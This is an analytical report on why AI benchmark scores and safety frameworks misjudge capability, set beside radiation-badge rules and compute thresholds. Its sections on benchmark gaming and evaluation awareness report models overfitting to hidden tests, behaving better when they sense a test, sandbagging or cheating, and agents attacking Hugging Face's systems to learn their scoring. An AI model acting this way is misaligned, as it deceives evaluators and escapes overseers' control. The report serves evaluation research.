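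If 63% of the successes used a retrieved fix, they contributed about 55 of the 87 points. The score fell by only 14 points when the model could no longer look up answers, so the model could evidently solve about three quarters of those problems itself. Counting them all as wrong would have given a score of 32%, less than half its score in the sealed test. This is a reason to doubt the equally harsh correction for ERNIE, though an agent and a base model may differ.

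Looking up answers also exaggerated progress. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open test and by 6.0 in the sealed one. Looking up answers changed some rankings as well. Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost tied in the open test, but GPT-5.4 led by 3.6 points in the sealed one.

### Training aimed at a benchmark

A developer can raise a model's score without using the test questions, by training it on similar questions or on whatever the scoring software rewards. Such training violates Prentice's criterion for a valid proxy. To look for it, Qin and colleagues reran a comparison based on MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 tasks from a coding benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

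These drops suggest that the models were overfitted to the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Testing a model known never to have trained on the original tasks or similar ones would help separate the two explanations. Both models' scores fell by a similar amount, so their ranking stayed the same.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also wrote down rules that it seemingly could have learned only from hidden tests. It did so in nine of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of computer skills, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in one. An AI judge counted these cases, so the figures are approximate. In one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions don't mention them. In an earlier audit that Qin and colleagues repeated in part, the model kept following a remembered rule even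 after the auditors had changed the task to contradict it, which at work would mean ignoring the user's request.

Kimi K3 had raised suspicions too. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model's coding scores were comparable to those of GPT-5.6, but that it performed more like the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the company's biology tests. The model also kept referring to a "grader", even when there was none. Uneven ability could explain the gap between coding and biology, but it doesn't explain the references to a grader as easily.

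### Choosing which scores to publish

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants can choose to publish only the variant with the highest rating.

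Even if all the variants are equally good, the highest rating tends to be too high because of chance errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of σ, the best of two ratings is too high by 0.56σ on average, the best of ten by 1.5σ and the best of 27 by about 2σ. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. That margin implies a σ of about 11, so the best of 27 identical variants would be rated roughly 21 points too high. On Arena's scale, a model with a 21-point lead over another would win about 53% of the votes between them.

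LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues found larger gains in a simulation but report them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena also objects that they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. Both sides have an interest in the result, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models on it.

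When a developer tests several variants and picks the one with the highest score, the higher rating is deserved if that variant really is better than the others. But picking the highest score also favors variants that were lucky in the voting, which biases the score upward. New votes can remove this bias. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rules as of April 2026 still let developers test several unreleased variants, but the score of a variant they release remains preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release.

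Training a model on the questions and votes that LMArena collects is a different problem, which fresh votes wouldn't necessarily fix. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on the live leaderboard.

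Developers can also select favourable results without any private testing. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search. Most of the published scores were higher than the model's median score across a range of plausible prompts. A developer who reports the score from the prompt that worked best during development would produce this pattern without intending to mislead anyone.

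### Prompts, tools and scoring software

An agent's score varies between runs of the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. If two models were each tested once, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Averaging four runs of each model would halve that standard deviation.

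Repeating a test in the same set-up doesn't remove the set-up's effect on the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. If an evaluator gives every model the same resources, much of this effect should cancel out when the models are compared. It doesn't cancel out in public tables such as the one behind BenchPress, because they mix scores from different set-ups.

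*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. Changing the rule that extracts an answer from a model's text typically moved a score by 1.3 points, and changing the type of prompt moved it by 7, but a few faults lowered a model's score by 80 points or more. Replacing the benchmarks' own software with a common set-up moved nine of the ten models at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. A buyer who chose a security model from the original rankings might have chosen the wrong one.

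The scoring tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used AI to write additional tests to catch code that looks right but isn't, covering half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes. The top five agents lost 14.6 points on average, all of the top 30 changed rank, and the leader dropped to fifth. Some of the new tests may be too strict, but the result agrees with METR's finding that project maintainers would reject many fixes that pass the automatic tests. Lenient tests most help agents that write careless code, so here too the error is at least partly systematic.

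### Scores that are too low

One of the largest errors found in the cybersecurity audit made the model Qwen3.6 look less capable than it was. One benchmark's software stopped a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so the software cut it off before it reached an answer. When Berriche and colleagues let it finish and separated the reasoning from the answer, its score rose by 85.9 points. An evaluator would probably notice a capable model scoring close to zero, but a fault that lowered its score by five points could go unnoticed for years.

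Scores also depend on how much reasoning the evaluator allows. In Jain's sealed version of SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.4% at its lowest effort setting and 82.0% at its highest. A regulator who tested only the lowest setting would underestimate what users could do with the model at higher ones. Refusals can also lead to underestimates, because a refusal counts as a failure but doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Most of the remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0 come from models refusing a task or running out of permitted output.

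Faulty questions also lower scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the reviewed tasks, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed those tasks, about 82 in all, and solved every other task would score only 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

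SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement, had the same problem. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, including 9.4% of all tasks where they most often complained that the tests checked too little. If the other 24.7% had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 75%, yet the best reached 80.3%. Some models therefore passed tasks with faulty instructions or tests, perhaps by guessing what the tests required, remembering it or looking it up.

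### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

Models also remark, without being asked, that they may be being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that recognition has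 declined. Both are also lower bounds on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted the internal workings of Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often in scenarios designed to tempt it, which suggests the ordinary test had made it look safer than it was. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which the effect differed between models in size and direction. In another 2026 study, cited by *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), models' remarks about being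 tested had little effect on what they did.

The direction of the error depends on how the model responds to the test. A model can look safer than it is if it behaves well because it expects to be watched, or more dangerous than it is if it misbehaves because it thinks nothing in the test is real. In a test of ability, a model may lower its score by deliberately holding back or raise it by cheating. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' main apparent motive was to learn how the evaluation scored them.

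Repeating a test doesn't help if the model recognises it every time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to know it was being tested.

### Remedies

The most direct check for leaked questions is to write new ones of the same kind and compare scores on the two sets. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit that found gaps of up to about eight points this way, though many leading models showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to reproduce the public questions word for word tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. Because the gaps vary so much, the book advises against subtracting the same average correction from every model's score.

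New questions don't stay new for long, because an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own service has to send it the questions, and the developer may keep them. A benchmark with new questions can also have other faults. When OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro for leaks, it found fewer and milder cases than in the older benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix, but many of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories.

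Independent re-runs under one set-up deal with much of the error from prompts, tools and selective reporting, but they are uncommon. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. Developers reran the competing models under a common set-up for only eight of the reports, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22, the developers copied at least some comparison scores from other reports. A common set-up also has to suit every model. Terminal-Bench's developers first ran its tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then chose limits that didn't affect the results. Version 4.0 of the benchmark has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

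Combining several tests limits the damage from a fault in any one of them. Ho and colleagues combine about 40 benchmarks in their index. If a developer inflates one score by 20 points, an average over 40 benchmarks rises by only half a point. Averaging helps much less if the same fault affects many tests. Leaked questions accounted for up to 16.6 points of ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks. The tests therefore need to come from different sources, and some should be private.

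Published raw results let other people find errors without rerunning the models. Berriche and colleagues measured the effect of some scoring rules exactly by applying different rules to the same stored answers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an automatic warning whenever scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5% of the scale between set-ups or between the organisations reporting them. A warning would mean that at least one score needs checking, but finding the cause would still require the prompts, settings and full transcripts.

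None of these steps prevents a model from recognising a test. In an experiment cited by *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. They knew the difference in behaviour in advance because they had trained it into the model. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models seldom have.

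## How rules and company frameworks use cheap measures

Employers can't calculate organ doses for every worker who wears a badge, and AI companies can't run a laboratory trial on every model they train. Regulators and companies therefore need rules for when a cheap measurement is good enough and when a better one is required. Most of these rules are numerical in radiation protection, while the AI rules are newer and leave more to the developer's judgment.

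### Which badge readings lead to a closer look

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments and employers on monitoring workers. IAEA's *Occupational Radiation Protection* (2018) describes two cut-offs for readings.

The lower one is the recording level, which the regulator sets. Doses below it don't have to go into a worker's dose record. ICRP recommends basing it on at least 1 mSv a year, or about 0.08 mSv for a monthly badge. A worker whose badge read just under 0.08 mSv every month could receive almost 1 mSv in a year with nothing on her record. In practice, services usually record anything the badge can detect. Employers treat readings above the recording level as effective dose, without correcting them, as long as ICRP's conditions hold (a representative badge position, a low dose and uniform exposure).

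The upper cut-off is the investigation level, at which the employer has to find out what happened. Employers set it themselves, often as a fraction of the dose limit, though a regulator may also set one. IAEA gives an example for radioactive material inside the body, with an investigation level of 5 mSv a year. If a laboratory tests workers N times a year, the intake of substance j that triggers an investigation is

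IL_j = 0.005 / (N × e_j)

Here 0.005 is 5 mSv in sieverts, and e_j is the dose per becquerel. With monthly tests and a coefficient of 0.00000001 Sv per becquerel, the trigger is an intake of about 42,000 becquerels. If only a tenth of the intake is still in the body when the laboratory measures it, a measurement of 4,200 becquerels reaches the trigger. Known coefficients thus convert a dose into a quantity that a laboratory can measure.

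During an investigation, the employer checks the measurement, works out how the exposure happened, estimates whether the worker is likely to exceed a limit, and decides what to change. For doses near or above the limit or the investigation level, the IAEA also asks for confirmation that the badge gives a good estimate of effective dose. This requires knowing the radiation's energy, direction and uniformity, where the worker wore the badge, and how that type of badge responds. The ICRP recommends calculating organ doses after an accident that takes someone far over the limit, but the IAEA's confirmation doesn't automatically require it.

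Some closer checks don't depend on a high reading. The IAEA recommends special monitoring when a new facility opens or an existing one changes substantially, and it advises people who wear lead aprons to use two badges. A badge under an apron can read too low, and if only high readings triggered closer checks, that error would prevent the check that could reveal it.

### How accurate a badge has to be

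The required accuracy depends on the dose. Near the annual limit, ICRP accepts an error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. At a fifth of the limit it accepts a factor of two, and at the recording level an error of 100%. IAEA joins these requirements into a smooth curve. If H is the true dose and H₀ the recording level, the acceptable range for the reading divided by the true dose is

upper limit = 1.5 × (1 + H₀ / (2H + H₀))

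lower limit = (1 / 1.5) × (1 − 2H₀ / (H + H₀))

The lower limit is zero for any dose below the recording level. For a monthly badge with a recording level of 0.08 mSv, the formulas give:

| True dose for the month | Lowest acceptable reading | Highest acceptable reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 mSv | 0 mSv | 0.16 mSv |
| 0.4 mSv | 0.18 mSv | 0.65 mSv |
| 2 mSv | 1.23 mSv | 3.06 mSv |

These tolerances help explain why an investigation level should be well below the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 mSv a year and a worker has received exactly that. Her badges could show only 13 mSv and still be within tolerance. An employer who investigates at 10 mSv would look into her case, but one who waits for 15 mSv would not.

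The tolerances apply only to Hp(10), so a badge that meets them can still read far above effective dose in a soft X-ray beam.

Neutron badges are less accurate, and in 2018 the IAEA doubted that any existing design could stay within 50% of the true value at every neutron energy found in workplaces. An employer can have specialists compare ordinary badges with better instruments in the same workplace, then apply the resulting correction factor to everyone's readings. Prediction-powered inference corrects an automatic grader in much the same way.

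### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach this threshold in about 29 days.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a developer whose model crosses the threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. Crossing the threshold therefore leads directly to more expensive testing.

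A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times as high, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The threshold is part of the law's definition of a frontier model, so a developer can't avoid these duties by showing that its model is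 harmless. A state agency must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.

The California law makes companies explain their testing, but it doesn't prescribe a particular test for each model above the threshold. Much therefore depends on what companies write in their own frameworks.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold identifies models that deserve further scrutiny. A capability threshold, such as the ability to give useful help with a biological weapon, determines when a company needs extra safeguards. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. They think risk thresholds are in principle the best basis for decisions, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for this.

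Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. They support using compute as a first filter because a developer can forecast it before training begins, when there is no model to test. They would not use it to decide whether a model is safe to release.

One objection to a fixed compute threshold is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that used 10^25 operations with 1.1 × 10^24, far below the EU threshold. A fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models as algorithms improve.

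A developer or user can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored higher on a coding benchmark at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, with no change in its training compute. Kasirzadeh points out that this extra computation, along with better scaffolding, complicates risk assessments made before release.

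These objections don't refute the argument for a filter, since Koessler and colleagues never treat compute as an accurate measure of risk. But a filter has to catch most of the dangerous models, and both trends make it more likely to miss some. Because a missed model may never get a thorough test, while a false alarm leads to some extra testing, it makes sense to set the threshold low and revise it regularly. The Commission's power to designate smaller models also helps, but only if someone notices that such a model is unusually capable.

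### Automated tests and early warnings

AI companies mostly use test results, since they can test a model directly once it exists. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 distinguished "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated tests that OpenAI can easily repeat as a model changes. OpenAI chose in advance which scores would indicate that a model might have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives provide further evidence, for example from outside experts or laboratory studies.

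This arrangement works if a dangerous model reliably scores high on the automated tests. A false alarm leads to a more thorough evaluation, which can correct it. But if a model scores too low, perhaps because the evaluator didn't bring out its full ability, the score won't trigger that evaluation.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Its early-warning tests use lower alert thresholds, which a model should reach first, giving the company time to respond.

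The less often a company tests, the lower the alert has to be. Kasirzadeh reports that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, required new tests whenever training compute had increased fourfold. Suppose a fourfold increase can raise a test score by up to 15 points, and a model becomes dangerous at 80. The alert then has to be at 65 or lower. If it were at 70, a model could score 69 on one test and 84 on the next. The company would estimate the 15 points from earlier models, and the estimate could be wrong for a new training method.

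### Anthropic's biology tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, shows how one company combines cheap and expensive tests. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and blocks more requests about biology and cybersecurity than Mythos, which is only for approved users.

Anthropic asks whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two automated tasks in virus research, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic isn't certain that the model could give such help in practice, but applies the safeguards for a model that could. This is a conservative use of a proxy, like accepting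 an Hp(10) value that may be too high.

In a third automated test, models design pieces of DNA meant to get past DNA suppliers' screening. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it increasingly doubts that the scores are "meaningful proxies" for whether the designs would work biologically. The grader may reject designs that could work and accept some that couldn't.

A model reaches Anthropic's higher threshold if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The company considers automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" here, so it also had specialists in biology and chemistry try to plan attacks with the model and rate how much it helped. The biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it the top score, which means help comparable to a world-leading specialist's.

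In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably distinguish the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the difference in expertise. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the higher threshold, because it rarely produced new ideas, its plans were overoptimistic and it needed experts to catch its mistakes. The company kept the stricter safeguards anyway.

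The costly tests may also have underestimated the released model, because participants generally used an earlier version without safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's, and says that this modestly reduces its confidence in the result.

### When Anthropic may skip the costly tests

Anthropic may omit uplift trials and other expensive tests for a model that doesn't "push the frontier", because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Claude Sonnet 5 is one such model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the most capable Sonnet model but less capable than the company's larger models.

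This saves money but depends on something close to the uniformity assumption, because a model that is behind overall could still be ahead in one dangerous area. Cheap automated tests of that area help only if they still work on the newest models.

It can also be unclear which model is at the frontier. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5. But on the company's capability index, as published in September, Opus 5 scores 1.27 points higher than Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards. The index isn't precise enough for a difference that small to show which model is more capable.

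### Anthropic's own capability index

Anthropic calculates its index, the AECI, the same way as Epoch AI's index but adds results from internal benchmarks. The AECI first appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant. The first version set its scale using the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic had given two models the same name. Anthropic corrected this in the next published version.

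A later post by the same consultant, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, quotes Anthropic's statement that it based the index on 11 tests for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 for earlier launches. If the errors of different tests were independent, this change alone would make the estimate's error about 50% larger.

The values for older models shifted too. When the consultant used the new values to predict time horizons, the prediction for Opus 4.7 fell from 18.8 to 15.4 hours, though the model hadn't changed. An index value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tests produced it.

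Anthropic has since used more tests. Its September card gives these values:

| Model | Evaluations | Index | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 46 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

The company calculated the intervals by recomputing the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method may make the intervals too narrow. For a simple average, results from random 80% samples vary only about half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. The index is more complicated than an average, so the exact shortfall in width is unknown.

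Anthropic uses the index to check whether AI is dramatically speeding up its own research, which would lead to faster gains in capability. Mythos 5.1 scores above the trend from before Mythos Preview, but by about as much as other recent models of its class. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration.

The index could easily miss a recent acceleration. It rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to about 162 in September 2026, or roughly 1.2 points a month. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is 10.8 points wide, or about nine months of progress at that rate. If progress had been twice as fast for the last three months, the index would be only 3.6 points higher. Errors that affect all recent models equally would cancel out when comparing them, so the trend is probably more certain than any single value, but a change over a few months would still be hard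 to detect.

Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on the index alone. It also checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research, and whether the model could replace its research staff. In daily use, Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts and failed to check important claims. On CoBench, a test based on real faults that the company's engineers had fixed, it scored below the 85% that Anthropic would expect of a model able to replace its researchers.

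Anthropic no longer runs many of its older automated tests of AI research skills, because recent models had already passed the best human scores. A radiation meter has the same problem when the dose rate exceeds its range. The IAEA requires the display to stay off the scale at the high end, so the user knows the true value could be much higher. Similarly, when a model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, its true capability could be much higher than the score shows.

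Outside evaluators also rely partly on companies' own benchmark scores. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 before release using Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. The model did very well on a task with a clear numerical goal but less well than experts on open-ended research and conceptual reasoning. METR tentatively concluded that the model wasn't capable enough to fully automate AI research or drastically speed it up.

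### How the rules compare

| Rule | Proxy | Target | Linking assumption | Margin of safety | What leads to costlier testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation badges | Hp(10) | Effective dose | Exposure is roughly uniform | Investigation level below the limit | A high reading, or work known to cause uneven exposure |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 | Systemic risk | More compute brings more dangerous abilities | The Commission can add smaller models | Crossing the threshold |
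| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 | Catastrophic risk | The same | Yearly review of the definitions | The company's own framework |
| OpenAI (2025) | Automated test scores | Dangerous capability | A dangerous model scores high | Indicator scores chosen in advance | Reaching an indicator score |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests | Critical capability level | Ability doesn't jump too far between tests | Alert below the critical level | Reaching the alert |
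| Anthropic, biology | Automated tests | Help with making weapons | A low score rules out the ability | Safeguards before the ability is certain | A model that advances the frontier |
| Anthropic, AI research | Trend in the AECI | Acceleration of research | Faster research soon raises scores | Other evidence alongside the index | Judgment based on all the evidence |

The largest difference is still that capability has no risk coefficient. ICRP's coefficient turns a dose of 20 mSv into an adjusted risk of about 8 in 10,000, but an AI company can't convert a score of 0.80 on a virology task into a probability of harm.

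Koessler and colleagues would like companies to work backwards, as the IAEA does when it converts a dose into becquerels. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable, then map how a capability could lead to harm, and use this map to choose a capability threshold. They found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and gave less attention to how likely that was. They also warn that companies would have an incentive to produce low risk estimates, and recommend that these estimates inform decisions but not determine them.

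The two fields also differ in who sets the acceptable level of risk. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan finds that government agencies commonly set it in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicine, whereas AI relies mainly on companies' own rules. The EU and California laws add legal duties, but neither gives a maximum probability of harm. Employers in radiation protection also choose their own investigation levels, but below a dose limit that someone else has set.

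Badges must also meet an accuracy requirement, but none of the AI rules in the table states how large an error in a test score is acceptable, though Anthropic publishes confidence intervals for its index. A factor of 1.5 would mean little for a percentage score, since such scores don't measure capability in equal units. A company could instead state how often a test may miss a model that later proves dangerous in expert trials, and check this by occasionally running those trials on models with low scores.
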